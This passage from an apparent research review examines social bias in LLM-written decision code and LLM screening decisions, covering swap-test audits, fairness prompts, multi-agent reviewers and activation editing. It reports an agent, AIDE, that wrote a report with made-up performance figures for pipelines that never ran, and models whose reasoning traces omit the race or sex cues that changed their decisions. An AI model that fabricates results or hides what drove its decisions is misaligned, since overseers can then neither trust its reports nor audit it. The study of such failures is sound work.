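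One possible explanation is that models don't notice protected attributes in a long list of columns. To test this, the researchers collected 280 programs with explicit rules and 280 pipelines, half of which used protected attributes, and asked the models which ones did. Average accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between the two kinds of code, so the models recognised protected attributes about as well in pipelines as in explicit rules, although they used them far more often when writing pipelines.

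A model that writes code has more to do at once than one that reviews finished code, because it has to decide which columns are protected while also trying to make the program work and predict well. The larger models did much better when the prompt listed the forbidden attributes by name ("race, sex, age" and so on). This instruction cut the use of those attributes to 2.9% for Qwen2.5 72B, 4.2% for Llama and 9.3% for Gemma 3 27B, but CodeGemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, still used them 76.2% of the time.

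Some of that improvement may come from clarifying which attributes count as protected, since the list included city and region, which a model might not consider protected. This can't explain all of it, because Llama had kept race.

Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, got a similar result by running the code. They had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions to judge credit risk, income and reoffending, 100 for each setting. They applied each function to real records, changed one attribute and counted the function as biased if the result changed for more than 10% of people. When GPT-4o could choose which columns to use, 99% of its income functions were biased by age, 93% by marital status, 78% by sex and none by race. When the prompt identified the tested attribute as protected, the share of biased functions was zero in all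 nine combinations of dataset and attribute.

The most effective of their other remedies was three worked examples with written reasoning, which reduced the figure for age from 99% to 6%. That reasoning also discussed the attribute by name, so the same effect may explain this result.

A score of zero doesn't rule out proxies. The income records have a "relationship" column with entries such as "husband" and "wife". A function that used this column could treat men and women differently and still pass a test that changes only the column for sex.

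A model can also recognise a fairness concern and fail to apply it within the same answer. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to score applicants to a programme for computer teachers. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and avoid disadvantaging certain groups. Its code then gave an extra point to anyone who was male or belonged to a racial minority. This may have been a clumsy attempt at affirmative action, since men are a minority among schoolteachers, but the prompt contained no instruction to do this.

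### Whether the attribute should be left out

Bui and colleagues judge pipelines by fairness through unawareness, the rule against using protected attributes as inputs. There are good objections to this standard. Deleting race leaves proxies such as a postcode, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that deleting the proxies too may remove information a bank has a legitimate reason to use. Correcting a bias can also require the protected attribute. Xian and colleagues' method, for example, estimates each person's group to equalize error rates. A pipeline that includes race could therefore be fairer than one that doesn't.

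Including protected attributes in a program isn't always a fault, because the program may use them to correct for bias. Bui and colleagues read 180 of their pipelines that included protected attributes, half written without a fairness instruction and half with the most effective one. All 180 used the attributes as ordinary inputs, and none used them to correct anything.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured the risk of discrimination, not its outcomes. They didn't train the pipelines, so they can't tell how many would have treated groups differently. They also didn't examine proxies for protected attributes, so a program that uses none of those attributes could still be unfair.

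Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, measured outcomes in a small experiment on skin cancer. They gave thousands of labelled photographs to two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, which write, run and revise a pipeline without human help. Each agent had to build a program that separates malignant from benign lesions. The researchers tested the programs on 656 other photographs, balanced between light and dark skin.

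They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their fairness measure was the gap in AUC between the skin tones for which the program worked best and worst. They ran each agent seven times with each of four instructions. AIDE responded as follows:

| Instruction | What AIDE's pipelines did about skin tone |
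|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | Nothing, and they never read the skin-tone column |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | Nothing, and they never read the skin-tone column |
| Keep the AUC gap small | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it |
| The same, with suggested methods | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it |

Even the last instruction didn't make the results fairer. AIDE usually gave more weight to photographs of less common skin tones during training, but its programs were still often close to guessing for the darkest skin. MLZero misapplied the hint to be fair. It used skin tone as an input and rebalanced the cases by diagnosis, malignant or benign, rather than by skin tone.

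Pipelines written by human experts were fairer and more accurate. The experts used the skin-tone labels to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. When told to be fair, AIDE wrote programs that complied perfectly with unawareness but still had larger gaps than the fairest expert pipeline. An audit that only checked whether a program used the skin-tone column would have passed AIDE's programs and might have flagged the experts' pipelines.

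The experiment tested only one medical task, with agents running on GPT-4.1-generation models, so newer agents may well do better. It also showed that an agent's own account of its work can be unreliable. Because of a bug that the researchers later fixed, some AIDE runs never executed a pipeline successfully, but the agent still wrote a report with made-up performance figures.

### Swap tests on finished code

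Explicit rules are easier to test than pipelines, because a researcher can run them without training anything. *Bias Unveiled* (2024) introduced SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 programming tasks for testing such rules, in areas such as social benefits, university awards, health programmes, licences and jobs. Each task defines a person by a list of attributes and requires a function that returns yes or no. Rabbi and colleagues have since extended this work.

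In one task, a model was asked who would be suitable as a journalist. It wrote a function that accepted people who had studied journalism unless they were transgender. The testing program runs a swap test on the code. It creates several profiles that are identical except for gender, runs the function on each and flags the function if the results differ.

The result is a code bias score:

code bias score = (biased programs / programs that run) × 100%

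The scores ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama 70B to 60.58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Claude 3 Haiku and Google's codechat-bison in between. A program counts as biased if it fails on any of seven attributes, so the overall score is higher than the score for any one of them. GPT-3.5's highest single score was 34.64%, for education. All four models are very old, and these figures are weak evidence about current models. The figures also can't be compared directly with those from the other audits, since Bui and colleagues counted any use of a protected attribute and Chen and colleagues required a change for more than 10% of people.

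The audits consistently found fewer explicit rules about race than about some other attributes. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku had much higher bias scores for age, employment status and education than for race. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found less bias by gender and race than by age in hiring or by parents' income and degrees in college admissions. Most models gave extra points to applicants whose parents were rich or had a PhD.

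That caution about race didn't extend to other kinds of code. Du and colleagues also had models write test cases, the made-up inputs that programmers use to check a function, and found more bias in these than in the functions. When they asked for a person at high risk of HIV, the models frequently invented a Black man. Together with the frequent use of race in pipelines, this suggests that models have learned to avoid explicit racial rules, a recognisable form of discrimination, more than they have learned to avoid using race in general.

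### Step-by-step reasoning

Rabbi and colleagues asked models to think step by step and consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness. GPT-3.5's code bias score rose from 60.58% to 72.65%, and codechat-bison's rose from 40.06% to 55.51%, while CodeLlama's fell slightly. The researchers think that writing out the steps brings out a model's stereotypes. The paper's Claude 3 Haiku scores for this prompt are probably a copying error, because they match its scores for the ordinary prompt to two decimal places on every attribute.

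Step-by-step prompts reduced bias in the other audits. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40% across nine open models. Most of that fall came from models whose code got worse. CodeLlama 7B's share of biased programs fell from 78% to 21%, but its automated code-quality score also fell, from 0.47 to 0.14. A badly broken program may contain fewer rules for an audit to flag.

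The four models whose bias fell most when they reasoned also lost a large part of their code quality. Among the other five, the average share of biased programs fell only from 61% to 56%. Reasoning may reduce bias in some models, but the overall average overstates the effect.

Sun and colleagues had more success when they intervened in the reasoning. They trained a detector to find biased reasoning traces, had a larger model rewrite those traces, and had the original model write its code from the new version. Across five models, the share of biased programs fell from 56% to 9% with almost no loss of quality. They then tested the method, without retraining, on 32 tasks from SocialBias-Bench, some of which involved attributes absent from the detector's training, such as religion and marital status. On these 32 tasks, the share fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. The method seems to depend heavily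 on training the detector on the relevant attributes.

### Fairness instructions for a team of agents

Companies increasingly split programming work among several AI agents. Rabbi and colleagues tested a system in which copies of GPT-3.5 acted as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester, each passing its work to the next. The system's code bias score was 24.49%, compared with 35.95% for the developer agent alone. The requirements engineer seemed to help most, probably because it selected the relevant attributes before the developer agent wrote any code.

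The researchers then added the sentence "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias" to every agent's instructions, and the score rose to 31.06%. They suggest that when every agent is responsible for fairness, none of them acts on it. But shared responsibility can't explain why the score was about as high when only the developer (30.54%) or only the tester (30.93%) received the sentence. The increases might be due to chance, because the researchers ran each task once. That left about 290 working programs per condition, too few for a difference of six or seven points to be conclusive. The experiment does show that a vague request for fairness brought no visible benefit.

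Their alternative, the Fairness Monitor Agent, gives agents specific jobs:

1. One agent turns the task into a written specification.
2. A fairness analyst sorts the person's attributes into those the task requires and those the code must not use. Anything that the task doesn't clearly require is restricted.
3. A developer writes the code from the specification and this list.
4. A reviewer checks whether the code works, and a repairer fixes any faults.
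5. A fairness reviewer compares the code with the list and reports each violation. A fairness repairer then rewrites the function.

The last two steps repeat up to three times. None of the agents receives the results of the swap tests, so an organisation could use the system where no such tests exist. The table shows code bias scores after each round, with GPT-3.5 in every role.

| Stage | Overall | Age | Education | Race | Employment status |
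|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 48.4% | 28.0% | 18.1% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Round 1 | 28.0% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 18.1% |
| Round 2 | 21.9% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Round 3 | 16.9% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 16.6% |

This is a 65% reduction from the system's own first drafts, which were unusually biased. The developer had the list of restricted attributes but still produced biased code almost half the time, more often than the lone developer that had no list. The ordinary team's score of 24.49% is a better comparison, and the Fairness Monitor Agent improves on it by about eight percentage points. The gain comes from the review step, where GPT-3.5's only job was to find and remove biased rules, and it caught many that it had written as the developer.

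Rabbi and colleagues also report that correctness rose from 75.80% to 83.97%. Their measure counts both the use of required attributes and the omission of restricted ones, so removing biased rules automatically raises the score. The score doesn't reflect whether the function uses an attribute sensibly, for example with the right income limit.

Nearly all the bias that remained after three rounds involved employment status. The researchers think the fairness reviewer accepts rules based on employment status because jobs and income are linked in the real world, the same association that led the developer to write them. The reviewer may sometimes be right to accept them, since employment affects eligibility for many benefits and SocialBias-Bench itself lists employee status as a relevant attribute for its benefits tasks.

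Restricting everything a task doesn't clearly require also has a drawback where groups differ in a relevant way. If a programmer asks for a function that decides who can draw a pension and forgets to mention age, the system may remove the age rule. Rabbi and colleagues accept this risk because people can notice and fix the errors a missing requirement causes, while a rule against transgender journalists can run for years without producing an error message.

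## Evidence from reasoning traces and internal representations

When a model writes a rule against transgender journalists into code, a reviewer can find it there. A model that judges applicants directly leaves no such rule, only a yes or no and often a reasoning trace. An employer can check for bias by reading the trace only if the trace mentions race or sex whenever they affected the decision.

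### Résumés for a named company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each person. They varied only the name and pronouns on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four fairness instructions, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to several paragraphs on why favouring any group is wrong.

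With plain prompts, the fairness instructions kept the gap in interview rates between races below 2 percentage points in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, gaps reached up to 12 points, even though the prompts still included the fairness instructions. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points with some individual instructions.

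Commercial models from 2024 and 2025 behaved the same way. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, then came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. An employer who had tested one of these prompts would have learned little about how the models behave with the others.

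All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the same direction that Wang and colleagues found in their 29-model hiring study. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the remarks about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those remarks.

Acceptance rates may explain part of the pattern. With the plain prompts, the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so a slight preference could rarely change an answer. With the realistic prompts, Mistral accepted only 40%, so many more candidates were probably borderline. If so, the added details partly exposed a preference the models already had.

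The models also responded to a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks anonymized the résumés and added a line about belonging to a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

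### Reasons that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender wherever they had found a significant gap, and also had GPT-4o read it for mentions of either. Neither method found any. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer, trained form of reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision for 63 résumés, but none of those reasoning traces mentioned race or gender.

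One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with a military background and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude evaluated it once under the name Tamika Williams and once under the name Todd Baker. Both times it listed about 20 years of experience, leadership and technical skill, and raised the concern that government work might not suit a technology company. It accepted Williams on the grounds that her skills would transfer, but rejected Baker because of the same background and because he hadn't stated his location. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency is apparent only when the two are compared.

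A single pair like this can't prove that race or sex changed the answer. A borderline candidate might get a different result after any edit, even a change from one white man's name to another's, and then the trace would have left nothing out. The evidence for an effect is the gap across all the résumés. Comparing names from the same group would show how many of the 63 decisions were unstable.

### Searching for unmentioned factors

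Karvonen and Marks knew which factors they wanted to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for factors nobody has specified. It reports a factor if the factor changes a model's decisions but the model seldom gives it as a reason. The program works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as religion or writing style.
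2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third model discards factors whose two versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the program collects the pairs where the decision changed.
4. A judge model reads the reasoning for those pairs. If more than 30% of the responses cite the factor, the program drops it, because a reader could have noticed it.
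5. A statistical test checks whether the changes favour one version more than chance would explain. The threshold gets stricter as the number of factors grows.

The researchers applied this method to seven models and three tasks. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, without mentioning it in their responses. In loan decisions, some models favoured applicants who wrote formally or had better English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applicants, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one and acceptable for the other.

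To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, in 40 versions, and the program detected the bias in 34. But it can find only factors that the first model proposes, and it doesn't determine whether a factor is improper. For example, a lender might have a defensible reason to consider whether an applicant understands the contract's language.

Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics far more than the other models. For one factor related to race, it mentioned the subject in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes counted a candidate's background in their favour and sometimes noted it only to call it irrelevant to a loan. Arcuschin and colleagues believe Grok has much the same biases as the others. An auditor who ranked models by how often their traces mention race would therefore rate Grok the worst because it is more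 open about race.

### Biased steps and biased answers

Some reasoning traces contain open stereotypes. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how well biased reasoning predicts biased answers. Five small models answered BBQ questions and explained their thinking, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each explanation was biased. The correlation between biased explanations and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. At a correlation of 0.56, one measure accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the other.

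The true link could be somewhat stronger, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype. They also found that all five models gave fairer answers when the prompt included their own unbiased reasoning, and that biased reasoning had the opposite effect. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer without fully recording what influenced it.

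*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) examined other problems in reasoning traces by giving five open models questions about gender from four benchmarks. The text never supported either the stereotyped answer or its opposite, so the right choice was always "cannot be determined" or something similar. Asking the models to think step by step had mixed effects. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 43% to 76%, but Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on StereoSet fell from 78% to 69%.

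Pearman and colleagues labelled 257 traces by hand, trained classifiers on those labels and applied them to 27,308 more. Openly biased statements were one of several faults in the traces that preceded biased answers. Others included contradicting the answer that followed and changing the question. Traces were about as logically coherent before a biased answer as before a correct one, so checking only for prejudiced remarks or bad logic would miss many of the errors.

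### Decisions that change with reasoning switched on

Reasoning may make decisions depend more on demographics. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three open reasoning models with reasoning switched on and off. The models predicted income, reoffending and credit default from up to 5,000 records per dataset, and each record had a copy with only the person's sex or race changed. The two versions got different answers in 1.7% of 41,404 pairs without reasoning and in 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 differences and created 3,508.

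To see how the differences arose, the researchers cut each trace into ten parts and made the model answer after each part. In pairs where reasoning created a difference, the two versions started with almost the same probability of a yes. By the end, the model was nearly certain of a yes for one version and a no for the other, with the probabilities of a yes 84 percentage points apart on average.

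Pan and colleagues describe these differences as bias, and they quote a trace in which the model's reasoning about income relies on gender. But the new differences split almost evenly overall, with 1,638 in one direction and 1,870 in the other, as one would expect if any small edit could change the course of a long chain of reasoning. The models always chose the most likely next word, which rules out random variation between runs but not this sensitivity to small edits. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour, would have distinguished that sensitivity from bias.

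Some of the differences have a clear direction. When QwQ-32B predicted whether defendants would reoffend, reasoning created 351 differences. In 269 of them, the model predicted that the non-white version of the defendant would reoffend and the white version wouldn't.

An audit of group results would miss most of this. Differences in opposite directions cancel out, so the gap between groups rose in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, fell in four and stayed about the same in one. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether reasoning reduces bias. An opposite error for someone else doesn't make the decision fair to a person whose answer depends on the stated sex.

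### Explanations for the people affected

A rejected applicant usually sees an explanation written for them, not the model's reasoning trace. If one group gets a list of specific reasons and another gets one vague sentence, the second group has less to challenge or act on, even if the decisions are the same. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested for such differences with 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each prompt stated a decision for five models to explain, and the prompts in a pair differed only in demographic details.

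Veldanda measured length, the number of separate reasons, emotional tone, hedging, reading level and other features. All of them differed significantly within pairs, with an average difference in length of 30 words. But the test compared the absolute size of each difference with zero, and two texts about two people will almost always differ a little. The study didn't compare explanations for people from the same group, which might differ as much.

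The signed differences are more informative, because random variation tends to cancel out. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this is based on only 40 pairs. Differences by race were small and not significant. Four of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

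Much of the variation in length came from Qwen3 32B, whose explanations differed by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote several paragraphs for one person and fewer than ten words for the other. This may be because each response was limited to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), and Qwen3 can write a long reasoning trace first, which could have left little room for the explanation. Veldanda removed the traces before measuring length.

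Veldanda also told the two most uneven models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or reading level. No people rated the explanations, so we don't know whether applicants would notice the differences or find them unfair.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

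Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, use traces to correct decisions instead of just auditing them. Their method has a model reason about the same case many times and gives less weight to the attempts that contain biased steps:

1. Four Llama models wrote reasoning for about 4,400 BBQ questions, which produced 255,000 separate steps.
2. GPT-4o mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased. It marked about 53,500 as biased.
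3. The researchers trained a small model, the Fairness Reward Model, to predict these labels. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means fairer.
4. For a new case, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each with its own answer. A chain's score r is the average score of its steps.
5. The 32 answers go to a weighted vote, in which each chain's weight is proportional to e^(r/τ).

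The user sets τ. A large value gives the chains nearly equal votes, while a small one gives more weight to those with the highest fairness scores. For one defendant, a chain that cited the reoffending rates of Black men scored 0.70 and ended in a high-risk prediction, while a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.93 and ended in a low-risk prediction. With τ = 0.2, the second chain counts about 3.2 times as much as the first. With τ = 0.01, which the researchers used for a Mistral model, the highest-scoring chain can almost determine the result by itself.

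Hall and colleagues tested the method on three tasks without retraining it. In predictions of reoffending, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Gaps by religion and sexual orientation in judgments of whether comments were toxic fell by up to 40%, and gender gaps in guessing occupations from biographies fell by more than 20%. Some gaps remained large, however. For comments that mention Christians or Muslims, the equalized odds gap started above 60 percentage points and fell by a little over ten.

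The reoffending prompts stated each defendant's race, so the models could cite it. Deleting race from the prompts would also have stopped the models from citing it, but Hall and colleagues compared their method with a fairness instruction, not with deletion. The method should be more useful for biographies, where clues about gender appear throughout the text.

GPT-4o mini's labels are imperfect as well. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 steps, and they agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o mini 75% of the time. GPT-4o mini sometimes marked a step as biased just because it named a group, and it missed implicit bias. The score also doesn't measure whether a step affected the answer. A chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its conclusion on other grounds scored about the same (0.74 to 0.75) as a chain that used race in its conclusion.

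The method can help only when some chains reveal the bias and others avoid it, so it can do little about bias that a model never writes down. Claude's traces about Williams and Baker mention only experience, location and presentation, so both would probably score well. Sampling more chains wouldn't help, because the model is given the same name each time and could be biased in the same direction in all 32.

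Training a model on such scores could make the problem worse. If traces without a group name scored higher, the model might learn to stop mentioning race while still responding to it. Hall and colleagues avoid this risk because they score finished chains and do not change the model that wrote them.

### Finding a race direction and neutralising it

Researchers can also look for bias inside the model, even when it doesn't show in the model's words. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Pearman and colleagues trained small programs to predict from these activations whether the model would give a stereotyped answer. The programs usually succeeded, except in the earliest layers, whether or not the model had reasoned step by step. They conclude that step-by-step prompting leaves the underlying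 bias in place. But a program could also succeed because the activations already reflected the model's answer, whatever caused it. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Karvonen and Marks did this with a method called affine concept editing. They started with the short, artificial decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, not with résumés. For each layer of the model, the procedure for race is as follows:

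1. Run the scenarios with white-associated and Black-associated people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its usual spread σ, so that numbers that always vary a lot don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u). Here m₁·u measures how far m₁ lies along u.
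4. Whenever the model processes new text, move each activation v to the midpoint and leave everything else about it alone: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the white average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 1, so b is 2. If one résumé produces a value of 2.7 and another produces 1.2, the edit changes both values to 2, leaving later layers no difference along this direction to respond to. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer and text position.

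A simpler method sets the value to 0 instead of the midpoint. In this example, 0 lies outside the range between the two groups' averages, so the method could produce values that rarely occur in the model. When Karvonen and Marks tried this method, it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

With the midpoint edit, gaps between groups fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also removed most of the gap between graduates of historically Black and mostly white colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction from names. This is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

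The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Candidates accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% and 79.8% | 39.7% and 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% and 75.2% | 79.6% and 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% and 76.2% | 83.1% and 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% and 69.5% | 53.5% and 67.0% |

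Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to bias correction. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If the rates of two equally large groups differ by 12 points and the lower rate rises to match the higher, the average rises by only 6. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. As with the fairness instructions that Christian and Mazor tested, a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the model decides each case as it would without knowing the person's race.

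In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks also found signs of activity related to race and gender in a model's later layers while its reasoning mentioned neither. If that finding holds up, a developer might use such activity to detect a bias that doesn't appear in the reasoning trace. They warn that they examined few models and could have picked out patterns that happened to fit.

### A race representation that didn't transfer

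Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success. They tested two much smaller models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. The university applications gave a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names.

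Their bias score compares the decisions that one set of qualifications receives under names from the four groups:

bias score = 100 × average over applicants of SD(decisions under the four names)

A decision is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, and SD is the standard deviation. The score is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if two groups are always admitted and the other two never are. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, so the name changed the outcome for between 27% and 31% of the profiles.

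Fairness instructions either made this worse or led the models to give nearly everyone the same decision. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised the score by 45%, to 19.60. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical brought the total increase to 70%, for a score of 23.07. Telling it that affirmative action should play no part lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. On the same task, most of the instructions led Llama to accept nearly everyone.

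Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of Gemma's activations that carries race. They copied a candidate part of one applicant's activation into a second applicant's. If that part carries race, Gemma's decision should match the one it gives when the second applicant has the first applicant's name. A training procedure adjusted the choice of part to make matches as frequent as possible. For admissions, the best part found used 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and produced a match 85% of the time.

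Replacing this part with its average over many applicants cut the bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for jobs, with little change in how many people Gemma accepted. Deleting it lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

The researchers then tested the representation they had found for admissions in other settings. Editing it reduced bias in job decisions by 63%. But when they presented the same university applications as a bulleted list, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. The edit also failed when the prompt stated the applicant's race. The bias score fell, but it fell about as much when they averaged the entire activation, including the information about qualifications.

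Stating race had also reversed the bias. Gemma, which favoured white names, admitted only 19% of applicants described as white in the prompt, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. The model evidently processed racial labels differently from names, which would explain why an edit based on names didn't carry over to labels.

### Why the two results differ

Editing activations worked better than instructions in both studies, but their findings differ on how widely one edit applies. Several differences in their methods could explain this.

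| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Size of edited models | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion |
| Source of the race representation | Scenarios on many subjects | One task in one prompt format |
| Size of the representation | One direction per layer | 500 or 1,000 dimensions |
| Where they edited | Every layer and position | One layer, last position |

How the representation was found probably matters most. Averaging over scenarios about loans, jobs and other subjects cancels out what is specific to any one subject. Nguyen and Tan instead searched for anything that reproduced Gemma's answers to one form of question. At the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, 500 dimensions can easily include information about the answer as well as about race. Editing them could therefore push the model towards always answering no when the format changes.

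Larger models may also represent race more consistently. The instructions probably failed because models this small follow instructions less reliably. Neither study tested these explanations. A simple first test would be to apply the single-direction edit to Gemma 2B and then change the prompt's format.

Editing a single direction in a large model doesn't always reduce bias, though. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a gender direction from models that recommend films and books, including one with 32 billion parameters. Afterwards, the recommendations for men and women differed more. The experiment removed the direction from five layers, the kind of edit that damaged Gemma 3, instead of moving activations to a midpoint.

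These edits also require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the open models, so a company that uses a closed model depends on the model's developer to make the edits. A developer using such an edit would have to repeat the swap test whenever the task or the prompt's format changed. The test would need to record how many applicants the model accepts as well as the gap between groups, because a model that rejects everyone shows no gap.

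## Evidence from systems in use

There is hardly any evidence about the real use of language models to plan allocations or write code that makes decisions. Such evidence has to come from systems where an organisation wrote the prompt and staff relied on the result, because in an experiment researchers write the prompts and nobody acts on the model's answers.

### Why field evidence is scarce

The closest thing to a field test of a planner comes from the Indian charity ARMMAN. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, which began choosing which mothers the charity's health workers should phone in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. But SAHELI isn't a language model, and it gives every mother the same weight. The paper mentions using a language model to steer a planner only as related research. Later work on that idea, such as *VORTEX*,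 still used simulated mothers.

SAHELI's trials show what good evidence would look like. In one, researchers randomly divided 9,000 mothers into three groups. One group got no live calls. In each of the other two, a different version of the planner chose 300 mothers a week to call. The better version reduced the loss of engagement by 31% and the other by 10%. These figures are averages over all the mothers in a group, so if a language model added weights for low-income mothers, researchers would also have to report results by income.

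The main obstacle to such studies is access. A company that screens people with a language model holds the prompt, the applications and the records of outcomes. Outsiders can test the same model, but they have to guess the prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding a few details about the employer to the prompt can change the result. Decision code is even harder to study, because people can rarely tell from finished software whether a person or a model wrote it.

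Working with a company doesn't always give researchers access to the inner workings of its system. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments with a language model that interviewed real applicants for programming jobs and rated their skills. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which built the interviewer, but the paper treats the interviewer's prompts as proprietary and says the researchers had no access to the system's internals.

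The interviews seem to have helped recruiters find better candidates, which is mainly what the experiments tested. There is less evidence about fairness. An expert who reviewed 60 interviews agreed with 96.1% of the model's judgments about whether an applicant had a skill. The expert disagreed with seven judgments, too few to show whether the model made more mistakes about one group than another. Only 25% of invited applicants in the second experiment completed the interview, and women dropped out 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more often than men. An audit of the model's ratings would miss the women who dropped out, because the model never rated them.

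### A prompt revealed by a lawsuit

Lawsuits can force organisations to disclose what researchers can't get. In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to look for humanities grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, has published the evidence. One staff member submitted 1,162 grant descriptions and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" According to the Miami Herald, he testified that he hadn't defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it.

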